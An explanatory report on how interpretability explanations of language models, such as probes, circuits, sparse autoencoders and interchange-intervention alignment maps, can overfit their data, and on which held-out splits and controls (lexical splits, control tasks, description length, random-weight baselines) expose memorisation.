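# What held-out data an interpretability explanation must generalise to before it counts

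## What is fitted when a model is explained, and what can be held out?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. The procedure that a language model follows comes from training, not from a programmer, and is stored in the model's parameters in a form that people cannot simply read. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) count a network's decision-making as understood when somebody can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach another practical goal, such as controlling it.

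Interpretability explanations rarely come from a model's parameters alone. A researcher runs the network on some inputs and picks the explanation that works best on the results. The researcher may optimise a million parameters numerically or choose 26 components from a list by hand. Either way, the explanation has been fitted to those inputs and may hold only for them. The usual safeguard is to score the explanation on held-out data, which are examples not used in the fitting. The choice of held-out examples matters, because some explanations pass on new sentences about the same people in the same phrasing but fail on sentences from another source, which are a harder test.

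This report uses "explaining map" to mean whatever the researcher fits or selects, such as a classifier, a change of coordinates, a list of components, a dictionary, or a written description.

### Activations and the indirect object task

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, has 28 layers and activations of 1,536 numbers. A prompt of fourteen words produces at least 392 activations, or about 600,000 numbers. Most interpretability methods are ways of finding something intelligible in these numbers.

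*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced indirect object identification, a task in which a model should continue a prompt such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". This example comes from *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025). A short rule solves the task: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates (sentence patterns with slots), 100 English first names and hand-made lists of 20 common words for places and objects. GPT-2 small, the model they studied, preferred the right name in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 examples.

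Sutter and colleagues use a slightly different rule for the same task, in which A is the first person mentioned and B is the second. If A does the giving, the order of names is ABAB and the answer is B. If B does the giving, as Kristi does above, the order is ABBA and the answer is A. The order is this algorithm's only internal variable, and an explanation of the network has to show where and how the network represents it.

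### What each method takes from the data

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property of the input off the activations. Here the property could be the order of the names, read from the activation at the final word, "to". A linear probe computes p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the activation, w a vector of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training fits w and b to the data, a total of 1,537 numbers for the Qwen model above. Researchers often use the data to choose the layer too, by trying every layer and reporting the best. High accuracy means that a classifier can extract the order from the activations, but it doesn't show that the network uses that information.

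Interchange interventions address that matter by changing the network's state. As *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines them, the researcher runs the network on a source input and records part of its internal state. The researcher then runs the network on a base input, overwrites the same part with the recorded values and lets the computation continue. For example, the base could be the Juana and Kristi prompt, which has the order ABBA, and the source could be "Friends Maria and Tom found a ball at the park. Maria gave it to", which has the order ABAB. If the overwritten part holds only the order, the network should now treat the base as ABAB and answer "Kristi". Without the swap, the base yields "Juana" and the source yields "Tom", so neither prompt produces "Kristi" on its own.

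The order may not be stored in particular neurons, so the researcher fits an alignment map φ, an invertible function that rewrites the activation in new coordinates. The researcher swaps a fixed block of those coordinates and applies the inverse of φ to get back to an ordinary activation. A method called distributed alignment search keeps the network's own parameters fixed and trains φ by gradient descent to raise the probability that the network, after the swap, gives to the output the algorithm predicts. The score on a test set is interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the prediction. For the indirect object task, Sutter and colleagues trained each map on two passes through a million interventions, with half of the coordinates in the block. If φ is an orthogonal matrix, which can rotate or reflect the space but not bend it, an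 activation of 1,536 numbers gives φ about 1.2 million free parameters. They also tried reversible neural networks, which can bend the space.

A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. Wang and colleagues traced the indirect object task in GPT-2 small to 26 attention heads, components that move information between token positions. To check the circuit, they replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average over prompts that contain three unrelated names, where no name is the obvious answer. They then measured how closely the circuit reproduced the full network's behaviour, a property called faithfulness. This method doesn't use gradient descent, but it depends on sampled prompts in two ways. They chose the heads by their average effects over sampled prompts, and the replacement values are also averages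 over sampled prompts, with one set for each template. For one group of backup heads, they used a cut-off of 2 per cent, which they describe as arbitrary.

One can measure how far a circuit depends on the particular prompts used to build it. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of language models that grade text, randomly split the prompts into two halves, built a circuit of the 100 strongest connections from each half and computed the overlap, repeating this ten times. On open-ended grading tasks, one model, Gemma-3-12B, needed far more data than on structured tasks before the halves agreed, and even then the faithfulness of its circuits was close to zero. Agreement between halves shows that the selection procedure gives consistent results, but it can consistently select an unfaithful circuit.

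A sparse autoencoder is a learned dictionary. It approximates each activation as h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where the d's are directions shared across all inputs, called latents, and the f's are the strengths of those latents in this activation. Nearly all the f's are zero for any one activation. Training usually uses a large body of general text and needs no labels. It adjusts the directions, and the encoder that computes the strengths, so that the reconstruction is close while few latents are active. A person then either reads the passages on which a latent is active and writes a description, such as "a first name that has appeared before", or searches thousands of latents for the one that best tracks a given concept. This step uses less data and more judgement than training. The dictionary can overfit its training text, and the description can separately overfit the passages the person read.

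### Risk, and the distribution behind it

To compare test data across such different methods one needs a common description of what they are testing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers one. (The title recalls a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and got apparently significant brain responses from a standard analysis.) On its account an explanation is a simpler stand-in for the network, and the stand-in is good to the extent that it answers questions about the network correctly. The average error is the risk:

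L(e) = 𝔼[ D( q(C), S_e(q) ) ], with q drawn from μ

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines an interpretability task as a triple (μ, E, D). The system C is the network together with the inputs on which one wants to explain it. A query q is any well-defined question about C, such as what the network outputs on a certain prompt after a certain swap. Running the network gives the true answer, q(C), while S_e(q) is the answer that follows from the explanation e. D measures the discrepancy between the two answers. The queries come from a probability distribution μ, and 𝔼 denotes the average over it. E is the set of explanations from which a method may choose.

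Familiar scores are special cases of this setup. For IIA, each query is a combination of a base, a source and a swap, with all combinations equally likely, and D is the 0–1 loss, which is zero if the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction and one if it does not. The risk, which is the average of D, is then the share of mismatches, and IIA is one minus the risk. If 80 swaps in 1,000 give a mismatch, the risk is 0.08 and IIA is 0.92. For a linear probe, E is the set of linear classifiers, the queries are about undisturbed activations, and D is a classification loss. For a circuit, E is the set of subgraphs, the queries are about knocking out the rest of the network, and D is typically a distance between two output distributions.

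No one can average over every possible query, so a method picks the explanation e with the smallest average error on a finite sample. That sample then gives too low an estimate of L(e), because e was chosen to minimise error on those same queries. Fresh queries remove this bias, but they have to come from some distribution, and choosing a test split means choosing that distribution. A random split draws training and test queries from the same μ and correctly estimates the risk under it. Holding out names changes the test μ to one that puts all its weight on queries that had no weight in training. "98 per cent on held-out data" therefore has no definite meaning until one knows what was held out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demands, among other things, that researchers declare μ, which they now tend to leave to convention.

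Geiger and colleagues derive nearly the same ingredients from the theory of causal models. Their graded notion of faithfulness needs a distance, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the mean. They also mention an alternative, from earlier work by Beckers and colleagues, that uses the largest error instead of an average. A single name on which the explanation fails would then determine the score, whereas a rare failure hardly changes an average.

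### What a split can hold out

With text, researchers can hold out at least five kinds of things. For each, the table shows what is new in the test data and what is repeated from the training data.

| Held out | New at test time | What recurs | In the indirect object task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences (random split) | The exact wording | Names, templates, topic, source | Juana and Kristi again, with a ball at the park |
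| Entities | The words in the slots | Templates, topic, source | Two people absent from training find a mango at the bar |
| Templates | The sentence pattern | Names, places, objects | "After Juana and Kristi went to the bar, Kristi gave a mango to" |
| Datasets or domains | Source, style, topic, labelling habits | The concept, and anything all the datasets share | Sentences from novels in place of generated ones |
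| Values of the concept | Part of the concept's range | Possibly everything else | Impossible: the order has only two values |

When every token supplies an example, test tokens can come from the same sequence as the training tokens or from a new one. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) studies models that read long sequences from hidden Markov models, which are random processes with an unobserved state. The probes have to recover the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to that state. The main evaluation trained each probe on a random 20 per cent of the positions in the last stretch of a sequence and tested it on the other 80 per cent, so most test positions had training positions close by. The researchers then repeated the evaluation with a contiguous block of training positions, and again with a different sequence for testing. Across 240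 pairings of a language model and a process, the median R² (1 is perfect prediction) was 0.986 for the random split, 0.970 for the contiguous one and 0.976 for new sequences. The medians are close, but for one slow-changing process the scores of Qwen3.5-9B were 0.88, 0.64 and 0.74. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that a block of 1,000 neighbouring positions visits too few of the process's states to train a probe on. If they are right, the drop comes from limited training data rather than memorisation, and a low score on a harder split is not enough to distinguish the two.

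*Latent Undertow* (2026) holds out whole datasets. It uses leave-one-dataset-out on 29 datasets, training on 28, testing on the remaining one, and repeating this for each dataset. Holding out values of a concept is less common, and for many concepts it is impossible, because a classifier cannot be expected to output a label it has never seen. It is more feasible when the concept is a quantity. For example, one experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* fits probes that predict latitude and longitude from the activations on place names. A researcher could fit such a probe without any South American places and then check what coordinates it predicts for Lima.

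A single study can use several splits. In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) ask whether a language model that has read a passage keeps one compact state that many later operations use, such as comparing, inverting or updating what it read. They used three families of tasks (relations between entities, the state of a program, proofs). In each family they fitted on 16 operations and held out four, along with unseen chains of two or three steps, and they reserved two of six template families for testing. They also fitted on two task families and tested on the third. Performance fell least on the held-out operations, more on unseen chains and templates, and most on the new task family. They kept all continuations of a passage on the same side of the split, and they chose the layer and other settings on separate validation data, because choosing a layer by its test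 score fits it to the test data.

### A lookup table with 19,800 rows

An invented example shows how much can depend on the choice. It uses the single template "Friends A and B found a … at the …" with 100 names. There are 100 × 99 = 9,900 ordered pairs of people, and either person may do the giving, which makes 19,800 cases. The explaining map in this example is only a table with a row for each case, such as "Juana, Kristi, Kristi gives, answer 'first person'". No rule connects the row for Juana and Kristi to the row for Maria and Tom. Each row needs one yes-or-no entry, and a map with a million parameters has, on a simple count, ample room for all of them.

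With 20 objects and 20 places, every case occurs in 400 different sentences. A random 80/20 split of all the sentences puts about 320 of the 400 in the training set, so the row for each test sentence is filled in and the table scores 100 per cent. If the researcher draws only 19,800 sentences in all, one per case on average, about 45 per cent of the test sentences have an empty row. For those, the table's answer is a guess between two names, so its accuracy falls to roughly 78 per cent. With ten times as many sentences, almost no test sentences have an empty row. More data, which normally protects against overfitting, therefore makes this explanation look better.

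If the names are split, with 80 for training and 20 for testing, every test sentence involves two people who have no row in the table, and the score is 50 per cent, which is chance. A map that captured the rule would score as well as before. In their main experiments, Sutter and colleagues used different sentences for training and testing but let the same names appear in both. When they separated the names, the near-perfect fit they had found for an untrained network disappeared.

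A map can also depend on word positions. In this template the names are always words 2, 4 and 11, so the recipe "if word 11 equals word 2, answer word 4; otherwise answer word 2" is right for any names and passes the entity-disjoint split. In a new template, such as "After Juana and Kristi went to the bar, Kristi gave a mango to", word 11 is "a", so the recipe answers "Juana" whoever gives the mango and is right half the time. Neither split is simply a stricter version of the other, because the lookup table fails on new names but works on the new template, provided that the map can still identify who is who.

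Separating names also reduces the usable data. Eighty names give 80 × 79 = 6,320 ordered pairs for training, and 20 names give 20 × 19 = 380 for testing. The researcher has to discard the other 3,200 pairs, nearly a third of the total, because they mix a training name with a test name. A random 80/20 split of the pairs would have left 1,980 for testing. The 380 test pairs also aren't independent. Each of the 20 names appears in 38 of them, so one name that the network handles oddly affects a tenth of the test. Rotating through five groups of 20 names puts every name in one test set, but the five sets together cover only 1,900 of the 9,900 pairs.

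Holding out a fifth of the objects and places as well leaves much less usable data. About 59 per cent of the 7.92 million sentences that the template can produce then mix old and new words and have to be dropped, and 12,160 remain for testing. This hardly matters for generated prompts, since a longer list of names is easy to make. It matters more for collected text, where one document may mention dozens of people and places, and a clean separation can leave very little text for fitting or testing. The evaluation in *Latent Undertow* holds out whole datasets, which requires 29 rounds of training for every type of probe. Only seven of the held-out datasets contain examples of both classes, so only those seven can be used to test whether a probe ranks one class above the other within a new source.

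## Why can a probe pass a random split by memorising?

In the 2010s, researchers found a real version of the lookup table in classifiers that judge how two words are related. In hypernymy detection, a classifier receives a vector for each of two words and decides whether the first is a kind of the second, as a dog is a kind of animal. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) gives the example of a training set that includes dog–animal, cat–animal and cow–animal, all labelled positive. The classifier may learn that any pair ending in "animal" is positive and ignore the other word. Levy and colleagues described this problem in 2015 and called it lexical memorisation. They proposed a lexical split, in which the training and test pairs share no words. Dropping the pairs that mixed the two vocabularies shrank the 2016 dataset from 70,679 pairs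 to 28,295.

A random split hides memorisation because "animal" recurs in the test pairs, where the right answer is again usually positive. The error shows up on pairs such as plant–animal. In *HyperLex* (2016), a collection of word pairs rated on a ten-point scale, people gave this pair 0.13, but two regression models predicted 6.95 and 7.39. On a lexical split, almost all the ordinary least-squares models failed to beat methods that compare word vectors without training on labelled pairs.

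*Hypernyms under Siege* (2016), however, compared the two splits on several datasets and found that trained classifiers did not do dramatically worse on the lexical split. The 2015 result may differ partly because Levy and colleagues had discarded about half of their pairs and divided the rest equally, which left little training data. *Hypernyms under Siege* also suggests that the classifiers learn regions of the vector space rather than individual words. If the vectors for general terms such as "animal" and "vehicle" lie close together, a classifier can recognise a general term it has never seen and still ignore the other half of the pair. A lexical split therefore stops classifiers from relying on memorised words, but not from using shortcuts that carry over to similar words.

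### One random tag per word

Probes on activations can take the same shortcut. A common probing task is part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. "Love" can be either, but most words nearly always have the same tag. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) tagged English text by looking up each word in a dictionary made from the training labels, and got 86 per cent of the test words right. A probe could match this accuracy by identifying the word from its activation and memorising one tag per word.

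*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. The method distinguishes a word type, such as the vocabulary entry "love", from its tokens, the occurrences of "love" in the text.

1. Draw one tag at random for each word type. Hewitt and Liang used the 45 tags of their corpus and drew them in proportion to their real frequencies.
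2. Relabel the training and test sentences so that every token carries the random tag of its type, whatever the context.
3. Train a second probe, of the same design and on the same activations, to predict the random tags.
4. Subtract its test accuracy from that of the probe trained on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

They applied this to ELMo, a 2018 language model, using about 40,000 training sentences. The table gives accuracies for ELMo's first layer above the word embeddings (the vectors that represent words without context).

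| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the larger multilayer probe are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the multilayer probe also gets 92.8 per cent right on random tags that follow no linguistic rule. It could therefore have reached most of its 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real tags by memorising each word's tag. The result on random tags doesn't prove that it did, because a probe that can memorise may still learn a general rule when there is one. Even the linear probe, with about 46,000 weights, gets 71 per cent of the random tags right.

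Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowered accuracy on the real tags but lowered it by 12 points on the random ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was then the most popular way of restraining probes, but it did not reliably help. On a harder task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, a probe with one hidden layer scored 93.0 per cent on the random control and 92.3 per cent on the real task.

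A probe can learn a control task only because the same word types recur in the test set. The random tag of a new word is independent of everything in the training data, so no probe, however large, can predict it better than chance. Hewitt and Liang state the resulting ceiling as the share of test tokens whose types occur in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that the best possible solver is a lookup table that answers with the most frequent tag when it meets a new word. Its accuracy is

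1 − (share of test tokens with new words) × (share of tags other than the most frequent).

If 3 per cent of test tokens are new words and the most common tag covers 15 per cent of tokens, this comes to 1 − 0.03 × 0.85, or about 97 per cent. In a word-disjoint split, every test token is a new word, so the same formula gives 15 per cent. Selectivity would then be real-task accuracy minus a constant, and would provide no information beyond that accuracy. The control task is therefore useful for random splits, where it measures how far a probe could exploit the word overlap that a word-disjoint split removes.

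A word-disjoint split isn't always practical. English has few determiners and prepositions, and they are very common, so holding some of them out changes the mix of tags and leaves those classes with hardly any training examples. A control task avoids this problem because it leaves the data as they are.

Selectivity also depends on the activations. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe was slightly less accurate than on the first (96.6 per cent against 97.2) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer, so a probe there can rely on it more. The first layer's higher accuracy may therefore reflect easier memorising rather than a better representation of parts of speech. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the language model got 74.48 per cent on random tags. This made it look like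 the least selective probe in the study, although other tests had suggested the opposite. *Probing via Prompting* therefore questioned the assumption that accuracy on a control task depends only on the probe.

### Description length and the case for powerful probes

Researchers can shrink the probe or its training data until random tags become hard to learn, but they then have many settings to choose. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes counting bits instead. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in the shortest possible message. If both have a probe that assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits when p is 0.9 and 6.6 bits when p is 0.01. Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the message length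 has to account for the probe too.

Their online code does this by training on growing samples. Alice sends the first block of labels without any probe. She and Bob then each train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retrain on both blocks, and continue to the end of the dataset. The total length is

L = n₁ log₂ K + Σᵢ [ −log₂ pᵢ(block i+1) ],

where n₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ(block i+1) is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks gives to all the true labels in the next. Voita and Titov's first block was 0.1 per cent of the data, and each further block roughly doubled the amount sent so far, until the eleventh completed the dataset. With 950,028 labelled words and 45 tags, the first block has 950 labels at about 5.5 bits each. Every later block is test data before it becomes training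 data. A lookup table does badly on the early blocks, where many words have no entry yet, and a long message records that cost even if the table is nearly perfect by the end.

Accuracy and code length differed most on ELMo's word embeddings. A probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7 per cent on the real tags and 96.3 per cent on the random ones, so by accuracy the random tags were better encoded. The online code took 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. One layer up, the figures were 96 and 515 kilobits, compared with roughly 5,100 for sending the labels without a probe. Of the ten probe designs tested on the embeddings, eight had higher accuracy on the random tags, but all ten gave a shorter code for the real tags.

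Voita and Titov also tested a variational code, which includes the probe's weights in the code length and prunes units that don't shorten the total. On the first layer above the embeddings, the pruned probe had 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random tags. Using a small probe and using a small training sample had been separate ways to make memorisation difficult, and the two codes gave similar results for both.

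Description length still depends on the data used, and the blocks all come from one pool. A regularity that holds only in that corpus therefore shortens the message just as a general one does. Storing "the" as a determiner also shortens it, from the first block onwards. A short code is evidence against the probe having stored thousands of unrelated labels, but it is little evidence of how the probe would do on text from elsewhere.

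Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues rejected the preference for weak probes altogether. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between the activations R and a property T, which is the number of bits by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before one sees the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty left after. A probe's average loss in bits can't be lower than H(T | R), apart from sampling error, so subtracting that loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information the activation carries about the property. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so on this view one should always use the best probe available. Proponents of this view also question why a probe should lose credit for memorising, when learning words is a large part of knowing a language.

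Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues acknowledge that, under the same framework, a perfect probe would measure a fact about English and none about BERT, a widely studied language model from 2018. BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different activations, so in principle one could recover the sentence from them. The activations would then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Researchers want to know how easy that information is to extract, but Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues say that nobody had yet defined this rigorously. Their baseline, word vectors that ignore context, left 0.39 of the 3.61 bits of uncertainty about English part-of-speech tags, while BERT left 0.23. BERT beat the baseline in only five of eleven languages.

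*Pareto Probing* proposes reporting a probe's accuracy and complexity together. For each type of activation, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues trained many probes and plotted the best accuracy at each level of complexity. One of their measures of complexity was how well a probe could fit its own training set with shuffled labels. For part-of-speech tagging with the simplest probes, the best input was a vector that encoded only the word's identity. They took this absurd result as a reason to choose harder tasks. When the probe had to recover the full grammatical structure of a sentence, which word identity alone does not determine, BERT scored 0.57 on their combined measure of accuracy and complexity, against 0.40 for context-free word vectors and 0.32 for word identity.

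Much of this dispute depends on the random split. When test words also appear in the training data, a probe's size affects what its score means. Choosing the probe that does best on separate validation words is much safer if the test words are new. The argument for powerful probes uses mutual information, which is an average over some distribution of text, so a researcher who adopts it still has to specify which text.

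### Networks with random weights

A control task changes the labels, whereas the random-weights control keeps them and applies the same method to a network with the same architecture but random weights. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word embeddings. A linear probe on its activations tagged 96.3 per cent of words correctly, close to the 96.6 per cent on ELMo's own second layer, but the probe on the untrained network had lower selectivity, at 20.6 against 31.4. Voita and Titov found a similar pattern in a version of ELMo with random layers above the embeddings. Accuracy was 95.7 per cent, against 97.8 for the trained model, and the online code was 294 kilobits long, against 192.

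*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with a fully randomised BERT and sentences from film reviews. The researchers averaged the activations over each of 300 sentences and correlated the main directions of variation in each layer with whether the review was positive. Some of these correlations had p-values below 0.05, as expected when testing many, and a standard correction for multiple tests would remove them. The result from a simple probe is harder to dismiss, because its cross-validated accuracy on the random network was above chance even though the network had never been trained on English.

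A probe on a random network can classify sentiment, probably because the network scrambles its input without erasing it. Each word still has its own vector, and the average over a sentence retains some information about which words it contains. The probe can use this information to learn which words go with praise and which with complaint, and what it learns carries over to the test sentences as long as those words recur there. A word-disjoint split can't fix this here, because ordinary sentences can't be divided into two halves that share no words.

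The paper turns the comparison into a significance test. The researcher fits a probe to the trained network and records its score, then repeats the entire procedure on B networks with fresh random weights. If k of these score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

The smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), where B is the number of random networks. This is about 0.048 for 20 networks and 0.0099 for 100. With 100 networks, a result misses the 5 per cent threshold if five or more of them match it.

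On 1,000 review sentences and 100 random networks, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks. For part-of-speech tags, only the middle layers differed significantly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against concluding that the other layers contain no information about parts of speech. Much of that information is already in the word embeddings and remains after passing through random layers, and the test measures only what the trained layers add.

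New test examples can't show whether a probe's score depends on what the network's layers have learned. In the experiment on place names, the researchers kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160m, a small open language model, and randomised only the layers above them. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of held-out places with an R² of about 0.45 from the embeddings alone and about 0.38 after the random layers. Most of the score was therefore already available from the embeddings, although the last trained layers did significantly better than their random counterparts. A researcher who tested only on held-out places might credit the layers with computing a map.

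A new split can catch an error that the random-weights control misses. Suppose that most of the positive reviews in a dataset concern one director's films. Training makes BERT better at representing topics, so a probe that has learned to recognise this director might score higher on BERT than on any of the 100 random networks, with a p-value of 0.0099, and still fail on reviews of other films. The control can't detect this because it scores all 101 networks on the same kind of reviews. Testing the probe on a dataset from another source could reveal the failure, as evaluations of probes on entirely new datasets have found. The random-weights control is also useful for other methods, since interchange interventions and sparse dictionaries can produce convincing results on random networks.

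### Which controls are still in use

ELMo and BERT are older models, and their figures don't describe current ones, but the control task is still standard. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) follows the original method for part-of-speech probes. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, use selectivity as their main measure of what a probe can read from two Pythia models at 19 points in training. Some of their probes predict how common a sequence of two or three tokens is, and for these the control task assigns each distinct sequence its own random value.

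Other researchers have assigned random labels to whatever recurs in their own data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 of the main probes beat the shuffled control. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studies networks that track a changing state through a sequence, and its control shuffles whole sequences of labels between inputs. The control probes did no better than position alone would allow, while nearly all the real probes were close to perfect.

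Some recent controls drop the requirement that made the original informative, which is that a word keeps the same random label wherever it occurs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a control task only as one that assigns random labels to inputs. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each of 191 questions about images its own random answer and tests with five-fold cross-validation. If each question falls in only one fold, a probe of any size will be at chance on the held-out questions, so the control can't show that the real probe had too much capacity. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) has the same problem. It shuffles the labels of individual examples in a three-way task, and average accuracy over 13 models fell to 0.332, almost exactly chance. This is a useful check for leaks between training and test data, but it can't rule out memorisation, because a probe that had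 memorised a label for each word would also fall to chance.

Fewer papers use description length. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) both use it and present it as an answer to the problem that high accuracy need not mean a property is encoded.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) also uses a word-disjoint split. It studies whether language models represent how many times a letter occurs in a word, and tests its probes only on words and tokens that were absent from their training data. Accuracy was above 80 per cent at most layers, which the probes couldn't have achieved by memorising a count for each word. They did best, at over 90 per cent, on single tokens in the first few layers, so much of the spelling may already be in the embeddings.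 Running the same probes with random layers above those embeddings would show how much of the counting the later layers do.

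## Does intervening on the model rule out memorisation?

A probe only reads activations, so it can score well by memorising words even if the network never uses what the probe finds. Interchange interventions are scored on what the network outputs after a swap, and a table of memorised labels outside the network would not change that output. Even so, Sutter and colleagues found alignment maps that score close to 100 per cent on networks with random weights, which can't do the task at all. Only some kinds of new test data expose such a map.

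### How distributed alignment search fits a map

Distributed alignment search needs a proposed algorithm, a layer, and a decision about how many coordinates should hold each of the algorithm's variables. If h_b and h_s are the network's activations on the base and source inputs, the swap replaces h_b with

h\* = φ⁻¹(u\*),

where the mixed vector u\* takes the variable's block of coordinates from φ(h_s) and all the others from φ(h_b). Training adjusts φ to minimise

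L(φ) = − Σ log p(y\* | h\*).

The sum runs over the training pairs. Here y\* is the algorithm's answer for the base input when the variable takes its value from the source input, and p(y\* | h\*) is the probability the network gives that answer after the swap.

The target y\* comes from the researcher's proposed algorithm, so the loss favours any φ that makes the fixed layers output y\*, by whatever means. φ reads the two activations and φ⁻¹ writes a new one. A flexible enough map could therefore identify the source input, look up the variable's value, and write an activation that triggers the right answer. Without a swap, φ⁻¹ undoes φ and the network runs as usual, so its ordinary behaviour would not reveal this.

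Some of a map's flexibility is harmless, because invertibly changing the coordinates within the swapped block, and separately within the rest, leaves the activation produced by every swap unchanged. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, prove that such changes within blocks, together with reorderings of the coordinates, are the largest class that preserves every abstraction built on those blocks. A flexible map can create a spurious alignment only through how it divides information between the block and the rest.

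### A map exists for any algorithm

The main theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* concerns maps with no limit on their complexity. For any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions, there is an invertible φ under which every swap between real inputs gives exactly the output that the algorithm predicts. The conditions are:

- **Countable inputs.** One could number all possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as one can with texts and digital images.
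- **No lost inputs.** Different inputs give different activations at every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that this holds with probability one for a transformer, the architecture of current language models, if it has random weights and exact arithmetic.
- **Reachable outputs.** At every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that would make the network produce it without a tie.
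- **Enough room.** The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- **Competence.** The network solves the task.

To construct φ, the proof first gives new coordinates to the activations that real inputs produce, so that no two activations share a value in any coordinate. This is possible because there are only countably many such activations but uncountably many real numbers. Any single coordinate then identifies the input. In a mixed vector, the block identifies the source input and the remaining coordinates identify the base input, which together determine the algorithm's answer.

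The second part defines φ⁻¹ on the mixed vectors by assigning each one an unused activation from which the remaining layers produce the required answer. The third condition guarantees that an activation producing this answer exists. Because the network is continuous, a whole region around that activation gives the same output, so some activations in it are always unused.

The finished map is a lookup table with a row for every combination of base and source. The invented example has 19,800 cases, so its table would have about 392 million rows. The construction works however the network computes its answers, as long as the network keeps its inputs distinct and can produce every answer from some activation.

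This is an existence proof, so it doesn't show that gradient descent can find the map from a finite sample, or that a map fitted to some pairs would work on others. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as "a form of extreme overfitting". The construction fails for orthogonal matrices, because a rotation moves all activations together and can't assign coordinates to each input separately.

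The condition that the network solves the task is needed because the network's output without an intervention must match the algorithm's, and no φ can change that output. The experiments score only outputs after a swap, so they can look for alignments even in networks that fail the task.

### High scores on untrained networks

The first experiments use a task called hierarchical equality. The input is four vectors, x₁ to x₄, of four numbers each, and the network must output whether the statements "x₁ equals x₂" and "x₃ equals x₄" have the same truth value. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network with three layers of 16 units to more than 99 per cent accuracy, then tested three algorithms against it. The first computes both equalities as separate variables, the second computes only the left one before the answer, and the third just copies x₁ into a variable.

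With linear maps, IIA for the two equality algorithms dropped substantially in the third layer. A researcher who used only linear maps might conclude that only the first two layers encode the equalities. But non-linear maps gave nearly perfect scores at all three layers, so the drop doesn't support that conclusion.

More worryingly, the same search reached over 80 per cent IIA for the algorithm with two equalities on the first layer of a network with random weights. This score came from the most complex map and was the best of five runs, in a task where guessing gets about half right. As training went on, simpler maps gradually reached high scores too.

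For the indirect object task, Sutter and colleagues used four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and an algorithm with a single variable, the order of the names. Only the two larger models learn the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect for untrained models. The two smaller models, with 31 and 70 million parameters, scored lower after full training than before any training. They suggest that activations in these small models bunch together in a few directions late in training, which makes the information harder for the map to extract.

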